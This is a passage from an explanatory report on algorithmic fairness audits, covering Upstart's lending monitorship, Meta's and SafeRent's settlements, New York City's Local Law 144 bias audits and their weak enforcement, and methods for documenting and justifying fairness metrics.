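Upstart objected that its business depends on accuracy, since lenders and investors fund its loans. It preferred to compare two models directly on the same parts of the data. This is the better way to find out which model is more accurate, because a part that is hard to predict raises both models' errors, and this effect largely cancels out in the comparison. But the comparison cannot show whether a small difference in accuracy matters to the business.

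The monitor's standard addresses the size of the difference, but its limit depends on how the tester measures uncertainty. With 15 measurements instead of five, the limit falls from 10 points to about 5, although the monitor thought this was too narrow. Model 2 would still pass, but barely. The standard would also require a company with an erratic model to accept a larger loss of accuracy than one with a stable model, which is hard to justify.

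Some lenders instead use the limit on accuracy loss from their ordinary quality control. If they would not rebuild a model whose accuracy had dropped by 5%, they also accept a fairer model that is up to 5% less accurate. This limit is easier to defend because the lender chose it for reasons unrelated to fairness, and a process auditor can check whether the lender applies it in both cases.

The parties never settled the dispute. The final report, Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), records that Upstart adopted nearly all the other recommendations. It now searches for alternatives whenever it finds a significant disparity and a ratio below 0.90, and it limits variables that could act as proxies for old age. Before the testing began, it had also stopped grouping colleges by their students' average admission-test scores. But it rejected the monitor's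 standard for lost accuracy and offered its own method, which it said could reduce disparities substantially. The monitor did not validate this claim.

Relman Colfax warned that companies will rarely adopt an alternative model if it has to be exactly as accurate as the existing one, and that even an elaborate search may then become "window-dressing". An auditor should therefore ask how often a company's searches have led it to change its model. Searches also need to be quick. Upstart had already updated its model by the time the monitor finished analysing Model 2, so the monitor could no longer recommend adopting Model 2.

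### Numeric targets: Meta's housing ads

Meta and the US Justice Department agreed on what counted as acceptable before testing began, whereas the parties at Upstart started testing without such an agreement. In June 2022 Meta and the department settled claims that Meta's system for delivering housing ads discriminated by race and sex. Meta agreed to build a Variance Reduction System, which narrows the difference between the people eligible to see an ad and those who see it, and to stop offering housing advertisers targeting options related to protected characteristics. In January 2023, according to the Justice Department's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc., f/k/a Facebook, Inc*, they agreed on numeric targets for the system.

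Every four months Meta reported its figures, and the consultancy Guidehouse checked them. The Justice Department (2023) said that Meta had to provide any information needed for these checks, and that the court would resolve disputes over access. Guidehouse verified that Meta had met its targets for sex and estimated race or ethnicity from January to April 2023, and again from May to August 2024. Liu notes that court oversight ran until June 2026. Meta's *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) also announced plans to extend the system beyond housing ads.

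This arrangement had all the elements of a compliance evaluation, but the reviewer had to verify whether Meta met the targets, not judge whether they were the right ones. Upturn's *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (2025), a report from a US non-profit, points out that Meta could meet them by "leveling down", for example by showing an ad to fewer men without showing it to more women. An auditor examining how the targets were chosen would ask whether the parties had considered also counting how many people in each group the ads reached.

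### Validation before use: SafeRent

SafeRent Solutions sells landlords a score for each rental applicant. Applicants in Massachusetts sued, arguing that the score disadvantaged Black and Hispanic people who pay with housing vouchers. According to Chien and colleagues, the plaintiffs objected that the score relied on credit history and did not properly account for the voucher, which guarantees the landlord's monthly rent. Landlords make the final decision, but Fortune (2024) reports that the judge let the main claims proceed after the plaintiffs argued that the score still affects who gets housing.

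In November 2024 the court approved SafeRent's settlement of about $2.3 million. For five years, landlords who request a score must certify that the applicant has no publicly funded voucher, according to Bloomberg Law's *SafeRent’s $2.3 Million Deal in AI Screening Tool Suit Approved* (2024). If SafeRent wants to use another score after that, an independent organisation that the plaintiffs accept must first validate it, according to Cohen Milstein, the plaintiffs' law firm.

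The ban on scoring voucher holders took effect without any audit, whereas the validation rule matters only if SafeRent develops a new score. The rule's value will also depend on what the validator tests. In credit scoring, validation usually means showing that a score predicts the intended outcome, such as missed rent. A score could do this well on average and still overestimate the risk for voucher holders. To check for this, the validator would need scores and later rent payment records for tenants with and without vouchers.

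### What investigators need

An auditor working under an agreement can ask for records in advance, but an investigator who arrives after a complaint may find that nobody kept them. Chien and colleagues studied 15 US enforcement actions and complaints over algorithmic discrimination and found that companies often supply incomplete or inconsistent information, either because they documented their systems poorly or because they are withholding information.

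Investigators may have to reconstruct an old version of a model from fragments of code and deployment logs, and use partial samples to work out what data it was trained on. If the hospital's developers had overwritten version A when they built version B, nobody could rerun the earlier applications. The hospital should therefore keep each version, its settings, and a record of when it was in use.

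Investigators also need to know which groups people belong to. When Allstate reached a 2007 settlement over insurance prices, it had no data on its customers' race, so it could not notify the people who might have had a claim. Investigators can estimate race from surnames, addresses and census data, as the Meta settlement allowed, but errors in those estimates make the measured disparity less certain.

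Good records can also help the company. When customers complained that the Apple Card gave women worse terms, the bank behind it could identify the factors that led to each disputed decision. New York's financial regulator also analysed the lending data statistically, and in 2021 it reported finding no evidence of unlawful discrimination.

### Who chooses the auditor, and who pays?

In 2020 Raji and colleagues proposed a process for internal audits, in which a company's own employees define the scope, interview those involved, collect documents, test the system and reflect on the results. Such employees can see everything, but their employer can ignore or suppress what they find. An outsider without the company's cooperation is independent but sees much less. Wilson and colleagues called their own approach a cooperative audit, because it gave outsiders an insider's access. This kind of access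 usually depends on the company's consent, and often on its money:

| Case | Who chose the auditor or reviewer | Who paid |
|---|---|---|
| pymetrics | The company and the university, by contract | pymetrics, before it received the findings |
| Upstart | Upstart and the two advocacy organisations | Upstart, up to $1.75 million |
| Meta | Meta and the Justice Department | Presumably Meta, which had to obtain the reviewer |
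| SafeRent | SafeRent, with the plaintiffs' agreement | Presumably SafeRent, if it develops a new score |

Wilson and colleagues considered working for free, but decided this would set a precedent that only well-funded auditors could follow. They instead took pymetrics' money as a grant to their university, and published the contract and budget. They kept the right to publish unfavourable results after giving pymetrics 30 days to fix any problem. A company that pays in advance cannot withhold the fee over a bad result, but an auditor who hopes for more work still has a reason to please the client.

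There were other signs that the auditors and pymetrics were close. Four pymetrics employees are co-authors of the published paper, though it states that they did not write or alter the audit's methods or results. At the company's request, Wilson, Mislove and colleagues also removed the section on model training from their separate report, *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, and referred readers to a less detailed version.

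The NAACP Legal Defense Fund's *Auditing Agreement* (2020) with Upstart allowed the company's critics to comment on the monitor's methods and draft reports, and it barred Upstart from dismissing the monitor without good cause. The monitor's pay did not depend on its conclusions, but if costs passed $600,000 in the first year, the parties had to negotiate savings, which could include fewer reports.

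In return, the two organisations promised not to sue Upstart over its lending platform during the agreement. Upstart promised to adopt the monitor's recommendations, but if it refused, the organisations could only end the agreement and regain their right to sue. The monitor had the final say over its reports but could not publish Upstart's specific test results. Readers therefore know that the impact ratio for Black applicants was below 0.90, but not how far below.

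## What happened when New York City made bias audits compulsory?

New York City set the same requirements for every employer that uses certain hiring tools, whereas Pymetrics, Upstart and Meta each negotiated the terms on which outsiders checked their systems. When enforcement began in July 2023, the city became the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. Researchers have since studied how many employers published an audit, how the auditors worked and how useful the figures are. State auditors have also examined how well the city enforced the law.

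### What the law requires

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar techniques to score, classify or recommend people for a job or promotion in the city. It applies only if the employer uses the output "to substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". Under the city's final rule, this means the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. The law would therefore cover an employer that lets the CV-screening tool reject applicants automatically, but not one that uses the same tool and tells recruiters to give its score and an applicant's experience equal weight.

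An employer that the law covers must do the following:

- **Commission an audit.** An independent auditor must have audited the tool within the past year.
- **Publish a summary on its website.** This gives the date of the audit, the source of the data and the date the employer began using the tool. For each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two, it also gives the number of applicants, the selection or scoring rate and the impact ratio. It must state how many people the auditor left out because their group was unknown.
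- **Notify candidates who live in the city.** At least ten business days before using the tool, the employer must tell them about it and about the characteristics it assesses. The notice must explain how to request an alternative selection process, but the employer doesn't have to offer one.

Auditors should normally use data from real applicants, which they may pool from several employers. If there is too little of this data, they may use "test data", which the rule defines only as data that does not come from real use. They may also leave out the impact ratio of any group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

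The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Each day of use counts as a separate violation, so an employer that used one unaudited tool every day for a year would owe at most $546,500, plus any fines for missing notices.

The law sets no pass mark. Under this law, an employer could publish version A's impact ratio of 0.70 and keep using the tool, while one that used version B with a 13-month-old audit would be in violation. Other laws against discrimination still apply to both. The law's supporters expected that publishing the results would let applicants avoid unfair tools, which would lead employers to look for fairer ones.

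### How many employers published an audit

*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a job seeker could find these documents. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers counted audit reports from 18 employers and candidate notices from 13. Among the 267 employers with open jobs in New York, 14 had posted a report and 12 a notice. Most employers in the sample hire Cornell graduates, so the figures may not hold for warehouses or restaurants.

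The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not use such tools, or may have decided that the law does not cover theirs. Some may have emailed their notices to applicants, where the students, who did not apply for jobs, could not see them. Others may have hidden an unfavourable audit. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer has broken the law. When the researchers asked the employers directly, 26 replied, and 23 said the law did not apply to them.

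Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, but employers have a reason to withhold bad results. A published low ratio could become evidence in a discrimination lawsuit that costs more than the city's fines. One employer had taken its report down before the study began, and an archived copy showed ratios below 0.8. The employer may have stopped using the tool, but it did not answer the researchers' questions.

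### How the auditors worked

For *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners involved in these audits. According to Wright and colleagues, several of the auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Some auditors also believed that many, perhaps most, of the tools on the market would fail the four-fifths rule.

Interviewees who knew how the city drafted the law said that vendors and large employers had lobbied for a narrower definition of the tools it covers. In public comments, civil-society groups asked the city to drop the words "substantially assist", warning that employers would use them to declare themselves exempt. The city kept the words, as industry groups had asked.

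Auditors also struggled to get data. The law places its duties on employers, but vendors often hold the records, and some were reluctant to share them. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that the city gives so little guidance on sampling that a dishonest auditor could pick the records that produce "stellar results".

Other clients had never collected applicants' sex or race. Some auditors guessed these from names, which Groves and colleagues say the rules prohibit. One client assumed that half its applicants were women. If an auditor assumed an even split among both the applicants and the people shortlisted, every tool would have an impact ratio of 1.00, including version A, whose real ratio is 0.70.

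The interviewees disagreed about what independence requires. Some thought an auditor could also advise the client on reducing bias, while others thought this disqualified the auditor. A few early audits were in-house, on the theory that another department of the same company was independent enough. The final rule excludes anyone employed by the company during the audit, so these audits did not meet it.

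### What the published audits contain

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent more than a year collecting every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, each covering one tool and one type of position. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had published an audit.

Of the 116 audits, 53% included at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This figure counts audits, while the earlier study's finding of nine low ratios in 386 counts individual ratios. A full audit under the city's rules contains 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race and ethnicity, and 14 for the combinations. Three of these are 1.00 by definition, because they belong to the groups with the highest rates. If each of the other 20 independently had a 2.3% chance of being below 0.8, as in the earlier sample, about 38% of audits would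 contain at least one low ratio.

The 53% also doesn't mean that half the tools discriminate. None of the low ratios came from comparing all men with all women, and some of the groups that produced them are tiny. In a hypothetical example in the city's rule, a tool selects 7 of 17 Native American or Alaska Native women, giving an impact ratio of 0.789. Selecting one more of these women would raise the ratio to 0.90.

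Gerchick and colleagues found more serious problems in how auditors produced the figures:

- **Test data.** About 16% of the reports used test data, and in some cases the auditor had generated applicants' scores with a random number generator. Random scores favour no group except by luck, so an impact ratio near 1 says nothing about the tool. In other cases the test data gave every group the same selection rate.
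- **Pooled data.** Readers often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit. Reports on the vendor HireVue's tools from JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington appeared to share some results. The rules allow pooling, but it can hide adverse impact at individual employers and positions.
- **Impossible ratios.** In 54% of audits, at least one impact ratio was above 1, although the law's definition divides by the highest rate. Most of these audits came from one firm, DCI Consulting Group, whose way of combining data sometimes made a different group the comparator.
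- **Missing facts.** In 86% of audits, the researchers could not find the date the employer first used the tool, which the law requires. In 62% they could not identify the job, which it does not.

For tools that score candidates, the required measure can also hide a gap in selection rates, because the scoring rate uses the sample's median as its cut-off, while employers choose their own. For the vendor's ranking described earlier, the published ratio would be 1.00, even though the employer with the higher cut-off selects women at 0.78 times the rate for men.

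Some companies nevertheless presented the audits as proof that their tools were fair. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even where most applicants' demographic data was missing. The researchers found a 2024 follow-up for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, though some employers may have stopped using their tools. Others posted the new audit at the old web address, which erased the earlier one.

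### When applicants' sex or race is missing

In 83% of the audits, some applicants' sex or race was unknown, and in several, these applicants outnumbered those with complete data. The law requires auditors to state how many applicants they left out, but not how leaving them out might affect the results.

Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far the results could shift. Suppose that a group has *n* known applicants, of whom the tool selected *s*, and that another *x* applicants did not state their group. If all *x* belong to this group, its selection rate must lie between these limits:

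*s* ÷ (*n* + *x*) ≤ selection rate ≤ (*s* + *x*) ÷ (*n* + *x*)

The lower limit assumes that the tool rejected all of the missing applicants, and the upper limit that it selected all of them. Dividing each by the rate of the most selected group gives the limits for the impact ratio. Suppose that another 100 people applied under version B without stating their sex, and keep the men's selection rate at 28%:

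| Assumption about the 100 applicants | Women's selection rate | Women's rate ÷ men's |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out, as the published audit does | 98 of 400 (24.5%) | 0.875 |
| All are women, none shortlisted | 98 of 500 (19.6%) | 0.70 |
| All are women, all shortlisted | 198 of 500 (39.6%) | 1.41 |
| 40 are women, none of them shortlisted | 98 of 440 (22.3%) | 0.795 |
| 40 are women, all of them shortlisted | 138 of 440 (31.4%) | 1.12 |

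The true ratio, reported as 0.875, could therefore be anywhere from 0.70 to 1.41. A ratio of 0.70 would be no better than version A's. At 1.41, men would be the disadvantaged group, with an impact ratio of 0.71.

Across the published audits that disclosed how many applicants were missing, 70% of the impact ratios had a lower limit below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that the missing applicants are unlikely to all come from one group. They also tried a milder assumption, that the missing applicants have the same mix of groups as everyone else, which is why the table uses 40 women. The share of lower limits below 0.8 then fell to 28%. This assumption may be wrong too, because people who expect discrimination may be less willing to state their race. Both percentages show how many of the published ratios are too uncertain to rule out a true ratio below 0.8, not how many tools actually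 have one.

An auditor can reduce this uncertainty by reporting how the tool treated the missing applicants, as Gerchick and colleagues recommend. Without that information, and allowing for changes in the men's rate too, the ratio could be anywhere from 0.64 to 1.41. If the auditor reports that version B shortlisted 27 of the 100, the range narrows to between 0.67 and 1.17. The ratio is 0.67 if all 27 are men and the 73 rejected applicants are women, and 1.17 if the 27 are women and the 73 are men. The range is still wide, but the extra figure takes almost no extra work to produce because the tool has already processed these applicants.

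### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a report that called the city's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025 "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The state auditors reviewed the same set and found at least 17 potential violations.

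The 17 possible violations concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and the posting of results, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. They write for DCI Consulting Group, which sells these audits. Nobody has fully investigated the 17, so some may turn out to be lawful. The true number could also be much higher, because both reviews covered only companies that researchers and civil-liberties groups already knew had published an audit. Neither review could detect an employer that used a tool and published nothing.

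The department relied mainly on complaints to find such employers, and it received very few. The state auditors made test calls to 311, the city's general helpline, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer. Even with a working helpline, complaints would reveal only some violations, because applicants who get no notice may not know that the employer used a tool.

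Wright and colleagues had blamed the law for this, writing that it gives the department no power to investigate proactively. But according to Timko and Schmidt, the Comptroller's office concluded that the law does allow proactive enforcement and that the department rarely attempted it. The department had also made little use of its own investigation procedures or of the city's technology office, which had agreed to help.

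The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it had limited resources. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to handle complaints better and review audits more closely. But it declined to study why it receives so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to investigate all of the 17.

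### What has changed since

The department has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, and more money and staff. In *Don't Try This in New York City* (November 2026), the law firm WilmerHale tells its clients to expect more aggressive enforcement. But the department also enforces many other consumer and labour laws, so it may not check hiring tools more often. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that the city is working on a broader strategy for AI's effects on workers and consumers. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect the city's own employees, but does not change the audit requirement.

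Other states have not copied the audits. Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) explains that Connecticut's law, which borrows from New York's and takes effect in October 2027, requires notices but no bias audits. Courts there may consider evidence of bias testing when hearing discrimination claims. Illinois does not require audits either, but since January 2026 it has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, which New York's audit law does not do.

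### Was the law better than nothing?

Before July 2023, no law required employers in the city to have an independent auditor test their hiring tools for bias, or to publish the results. Wright and colleagues argue that, despite its flaws, the audit law made some employers measure outcomes, discuss what their tools do and ask whether they need them. One auditor called the law "the first pancake", telling Groves and colleagues that a bad first attempt was still necessary.

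Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* reports that some employers stopped using the tools even without enforcement. Applicants may not be better off, because the law does not require anyone to measure the bias of the recruiters who replace a tool.

The defence is stronger on disclosure. Some employers published unfavourable results, and Gerchick and colleagues could expose the random scores only because the reports were public. But an applicant would learn little from most of these audits, and there is no evidence that the law has reduced discrimination.

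Better enforcement would solve only some of the problems, because others come from the law itself or from the auditors:

| Source of the fault | What went wrong | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The law | Employers decide whether it covers them | Cover any tool that scores or ranks applicants, however the employer uses the result |
| The law | Audits are scattered across websites and can disappear | Require employers to file them in a public register |
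| The law | Duties fall on employers, while vendors hold much of the data | Give vendors duties too, though a city may lack the power to do so |
| The audits | Auditors guessed applicants' sex or race, or left out required facts | Set professional standards and a common format |
| The enforcement | The department missed problems in published audits and did not look for missing ones | Check audits against a fixed list and seek out employers that use known tools |

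Both the law and the auditors are partly to blame for the random scores. The rule allowed test data and set no standard for how realistic it had to be, but it didn't require auditors to use numbers unrelated to the tool.

The law most obviously lacks a pass mark, and Wright and colleagues suggest adding one, even if it is arbitrary. A minimum ratio of 0.8 for every group would fail the tool in the city's own example because of a single applicant out of 17. Such failures would be rarer if a tool failed only when the gap was also statistically significant. A pass mark would also give employers another reason to choose flattering data or declare their tools exempt, so the city would first need to settle which tools the law covers and what data auditors may use.

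## How can a fairness decision be explained?

A rejected applicant might ask the public hospital why the tool left her off the shortlist. To answer, the hospital has to examine the model and find out which parts of her CV lowered her score. She might also ask why the hospital considers the tool fair enough to use at all. The people who chose one measure of fairness over another can answer that by giving their reasons.

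The best-known dispute over fairness measures centred on the second question. It concerned COMPAS, a US tool that scores how likely defendants are to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black people were more likely than White people to have received a medium or high score. Northpointe, the developer, replied that a given score meant roughly the same chance of reoffending for both groups. *Fairness Hacking* (Meding and Hagendorff, 2023) explains that no tool could have met both standards, because the groups' reoffending rates differed. According to *Fair by design* (Kaas, Burr and colleagues, 2024), the company had not made public why it chose its standard over the others. Outsiders could therefore dispute the company's figures, but not its reasons for choosing that standard.

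### What the existing formats record

In *What goes into an explanation?* the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), lists six types of explanation. They include a "rationale explanation" of why a system produced a result and a "fairness explanation" of what the organisation did to avoid bias. The fairness explanation covers the data, the design, the outcomes and training for staff who use the system. An organisation should state which formal definition of fairness it chose and why. It should also be able to tell an individual how the system treated similar people, for example whether someone who differed only in sex would have received the same result. The guidance doesn't mention how large a gap in results the organisation accepts.

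The Alan Turing Institute's workbook contains two templates. In the first, the bias self-assessment, a team lists the biases that could arise at each stage of a project and what it will do about them. Leslie and colleagues advise starting this at the planning stage and updating it throughout the project. The second, the Fairness Position Statement, is a public document with space for the date, team members, chosen metrics and rationale. It has no separate space for rejected metrics, drawbacks or objections, so a team could complete it truthfully without mentioning any of them.

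*Explaining How Your AI System is Fair* (Ruf and Detyniecki, 2021) proposes a decision tree that leads from ethical principles to a metric. At each branch the team answers a question, such as which type of error matters more, and writes down its reason. The paper's example is a rapid Covid-19 test that should work equally well for people under and over 60. At one branch the team answers whether reliable data on the true result exist, and here they do, because laboratory PCR tests can supply them. The hospital has no such test of who is qualified. If it answered no at this branch, it might end up comparing selection rates instead of true positive rates.

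Critics can use the written reasons to see exactly where they disagree with the team. But Ruf and Detyniecki assume that experts will agree on a decision tree, and whoever draws it decides which metrics a team can reach. In *AI-fairness*, Ciatto, Matteini and colleagues suggest a more flexible version, a questionnaire that experts in law, sociology, statistics and computer science keep revising. Managers answer the questions with help from developers, and the software may recommend answers but may not make the decision.

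IEEE, an international association of engineers, offers a free standard on algorithmic bias, IEEE 7003-2024 (IEEE, 2025). It covers how to choose validation data, set the limits within which a system should be used, and stop users from misreading its results. Its central document is the "bias profile", which, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), records everything the organisation considers about bias from the first design until it retires the system. IEEE distinguishes harmful bias from "productive bias", which a system needs to do its job. A hiring tool should favour qualified applicants, for example, so the hospital would have to say which of the tool's biases it wants. This running record can include details that a one-page statement leaves out, such as who changed a limit and when, but it is also much longer, and a reader may struggle to find the argument in it.

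### A written explanation of version B

None of these formats guarantees a good explanation, but any of them could hold one. The hospital's might read as follows:

> From 3 March the hospital will use version B of the screening tool. We want a qualified woman to have the same chance of an interview as a qualified man. In a test on 1,000 applications, version B shortlisted 47.5% of the qualified women and 47.3% of the qualified men, compared with 45% and 50% for version A. We considered requiring the shares of shortlisted women and men who are qualified to be within five percentage points of each other. Only version A meets this rule, and we rejected the rule because version A gives qualified women a smaller chance. However, only 78% of the women on version B's list are qualified, compared with 86% under version A, and the list contains eight fewer qualified men. The head of recruitment opposed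 version B for this reason. She expects interviewers who meet more unqualified women to start doubting the qualified ones. We will review the decision on 3 September, using interview results for women and men. The personnel director, who approved it, must suspend the tool sooner if women's selection rate falls below 80% of men's in any quarter.

Readers can check the figures and dispute the reasons. The head of recruitment has also made a prediction that the hospital can test in September. However, the text omits how the hospital decided who was qualified and whether the developers looked for a third version. It reads smoothly, so a reader could easily miss these gaps.

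### The same decision as an assurance case

An assurance case makes such gaps easier to see. It is a structured argument that links a claim about a system to the evidence for it. Engineers have long used assurance cases to argue that dangerous systems are safe. The University of York developed one common notation, Goal Structuring Notation, in the 1990s for industries such as nuclear power, according to *Ethical Assurance* (2021).

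Kaas and colleagues apply the method to fairness, using the example of a tool that predicts which patients with type 2 diabetes will develop high blood pressure. The main claim, that the tool is fair, is too vague to test, so the team divides it into narrower claims, such as that the tool does not discriminate against marginalised groups of patients, and keeps dividing until evidence can support each claim directly. Minutes of meetings can support a claim about who took part in the design, and measurements can support a claim about results. The team can also make claims about people other than patients, such as doctors who might lose skills by relying on the tool. In the example, the developers had assessed the model's overall performance by its accuracy and by the agreement between predicted and actual values, but neither measure would show whether the model worked equally well for different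 groups.

The table sets out part of the hospital's argument, using the elements of Goal Structuring Notation that *LLMs as Judges* (2025) describes. An "undeveloped" mark, drawn in that notation as a hollow diamond, means that a line of argument is incomplete.

| Element | The hospital's argument |
|---|---|
| Main claim | Version B is acceptably fair to the women and men who apply |
| Context | The argument covers shortlisting only, and compares all women with all men |
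| Justification | Applicants are competing for interviews, so their chance of getting one matters most |
| Claim 1 | Qualified women and men have about the same chance of being shortlisted |
| Evidence for claim 1 | Test results: 76 of 160 qualified women and 142 of 300 qualified men |
| Assumption behind claim 1 | The recruiters who judged who was qualified did so without bias |
| Claim 2 | No available version offers equal chances at a lower cost in precision |
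| Evidence for claim 2 | None: undeveloped |
| Claim 3 | Version B is the version that screens applicants |
| Evidence for claim 3 | Version numbers in the tool's log |

A critic can now identify a weakness in each claim. The evidence for claim 1 is weaker than the nearly identical percentages suggest, because with so few qualified applicants, the test results are compatible with an underlying gap of more than nine percentage points in either direction.

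Claim 2 may be false. The equally accurate alternative to version A described earlier gives qualified men and women almost the same chance of being shortlisted (48% and 49%), and in both groups 84% of the people it shortlists are qualified. If the developers could build that model, the disadvantage that the hospital attributes to its choice would be avoidable. Claim 3 would not hold if the log contained version A's number, as it did in the earlier audit.

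### What people outside the field want

Researchers from the University of Glasgow and Fujitsu have run three studies of how people without AI training choose fairness standards. All three used a simple model that rates people's credit as good or bad, based on 20 facts about each of 1,000 people in a German data set.

*EARN Fairness* (Luo, Nakao and colleagues, 2025) gave 18 people an interactive tool that explained eight fairness metrics. The participants each ranked their three favourites, then met in teams that had to agree on a standard. The researchers deliberately teamed up people with different preferences. Nobody ranked demographic parity first, although it is close to what New York's bias audits measure. Seven people chose conditional statistical parity, which compares approval rates only among people who are alike in relevant ways, such as their savings. Nine preferred a metric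 that checks whether the system treats individuals consistently. One such metric, counterfactual fairness, requires a person's result to stay the same if only a characteristic such as sex changes.

All three teams reached agreement by combining metrics. Two put conditional statistical parity first and kept an individual check as a backup, and the third reversed the order. Discussion in one team deadlocked after every member defended their own first choice, and in another a few members dominated. The teams didn't have to build a model that met their combined standard, which may have made agreement easier than it would be in practice.

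Luo and colleagues describe the participants' limits as stricter than the law's, because the participants accepted an average gap of 9.3% between groups. This comparison is doubtful because the participants set limits on the difference between two rates, while the four-fifths rule limits their ratio. Version A's gap in selection rates is nine percentage points, which is within the participants' average limit, but its impact ratio of 0.70 fails the four-fifths rule.

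The second study also let participants decide which characteristics to protect. In *I think this is fair*, Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2026) analysed individual sessions with 26 people, who ranked the characteristics, matched each to a metric and set a limit. Experts who use this data set usually examine age, sex and foreign-worker status. Together, the participants chose 19 of the 20 characteristics, with an average of six each. Fifteen wanted to check for unfairness based on an applicant's telephone record, which some considered irrelevant to credit. Twenty people used different metrics for different characteristics, and again nobody chose demographic parity. Ten changed their priorities during the session, and nine said the metrics took considerable effort to understand.

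The researchers recruited 30 people but left four out of the main analysis. Those four thought a lender should base its decisions on people's ability to repay, and were less interested in comparing results between groups. Leaving them out made the data easier to analyse, but the main results therefore omit people who rejected the usual framing of the problem.

In *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* (Luo, Ghanta and colleagues, 2026), 18 people described fairness in their own words before seeing any metrics. They typically began by looking at what information the model used and imagining whom it might harm. Thirteen put themselves in someone else's position, and five drew on their own experience, such as being rejected as an immigrant. The participants then turned their ideas into measurable criteria with the help of software and a researcher, and set limits,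 mostly between 0% and 20%.

Only 15 of the participants' 47 criteria used an existing metric unchanged. Another 18 were about procedure, such as not using an applicant's sex or giving credit history less weight than savings. The setup may have encouraged both kinds of criteria, because the researchers explained eight existing metrics before participants wrote their own criteria, and the software had a section for procedural rules.

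These are small studies of mostly young volunteers who had no real loan at stake, and hiring may raise other concerns. But the participants repeatedly asked what information a system uses and how it treats similar people, and the hospital's explanation covers neither. The hospital could add whether the tool receives applicants' sex, and how often changing only the name on an application changes the result. Saying that the tool doesn't receive applicants' sex would not be enough, because career breaks can act as a proxy for it.

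### Different readers

An auditor needs enough detail to repeat the hospital's calculations. This includes the test data, the definition of "qualified", the version numbers, and any metrics that the team calculated but did not use. The auditor also needs names and dates to check who made the decision and when.

A rejected applicant needs a shorter explanation. A qualified woman cannot learn from group averages whether version B wrongly rejected her. The ICO suggests telling people how the system treated others like them and whom to contact for a human review. Recruiters need the explanation too, because applicants will often ask them first.

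A regulator has to decide whether the choice was lawful, which can depend on whether the hospital could have used a less discriminatory tool. The undeveloped claim in the assurance case would therefore matter more to a regulator than to most applicants. A regulator that oversees many employers can also compare their answers if they all use the same format.

Explanations written separately for each reader may conflict. If the hospital tells applicants that it chose version B to give qualified women an equal chance, but tells the regulator that it wanted a stronger applicant pool, at least one of them has an incomplete account. An organisation can reduce this risk by keeping one dated record and drawing the shorter explanations from it.

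### Can an organisation justify anything afterwards?

If the hospital had chosen version A, it could have written an equally persuasive explanation. It could have argued that interviewers must be able to trust the women on the list as much as the men, so the two groups' precision should differ by no more than five percentage points. It could have added that version A meets this rule and classifies slightly more applicants correctly than version B. Every figure would be accurate, even if the hospital had invented the rule after seeing the results.

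When this is deliberate, Meding and Hagendorff call it "fairness hacking", after p-hacking, in which researchers try different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result. A developer can calculate many fairness metrics and report only a flattering one, or keep one metric and change which characteristics it compares. Meding and Hagendorff demonstrated both methods on real data, including a survey of medical spending with 134 characteristics that each divide people into two groups. They use the COMPAS dispute to show how easily each side can find a metric that supports it, but they do not accuse either side of fairness hacking.

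A polished assurance case no longer shows that anyone thought hard about it, because a language model may have drafted the argument. *Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis* (2026) cites research on using language models this way.

A better protection is to record the reasons before anyone knows the results. Scientists do this by registering a study's plan with a neutral party. The hospital could give an outside auditor its metric, the groups it will compare and the gap it will tolerate. If it later changed the plan, it would add a dated amendment and leave the original in place. However, a date proves only that a document existed by then, and the team may already have looked at the results. The hospital can largely avoid this problem by testing the tool on applications that arrive after it has registered the plan.

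The plan should include the full list of comparisons, because adding comparisons can make a gap statistically insignificant even when the statistical method is sound. The Bonferroni correction, which Meding and Hagendorff use as an example, reduces false alarms by dividing the usual 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. Version A's gap in selection rates has a p-value of about 0.16%, so it is significant when tested alone. If the hospital also tested 39 irrelevant characteristics, the threshold would fall to 0.125% and the gap would no longer count as significant.

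Such corrections do not help anyone choose between metrics. Meding and Hagendorff describe the remedies for metric-shopping as "still in their infancy". One partial remedy is to report every metric on a list agreed in advance, so that readers of a favourable explanation of version B would also see its lower precision for women. Another is to require the organisation to apply its stated reasons consistently, because an invented reason is harder to maintain over several decisions than over one. If the hospital says that qualified people should have equal chances, it should apply the same standard to older applicants and to the tool's next version, even when the results are embarrassing.

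If the hospital recorded its reason early, the date shows that it did not choose the standard to fit the result. The reason may still be a bad one, so people have to judge the standard itself.

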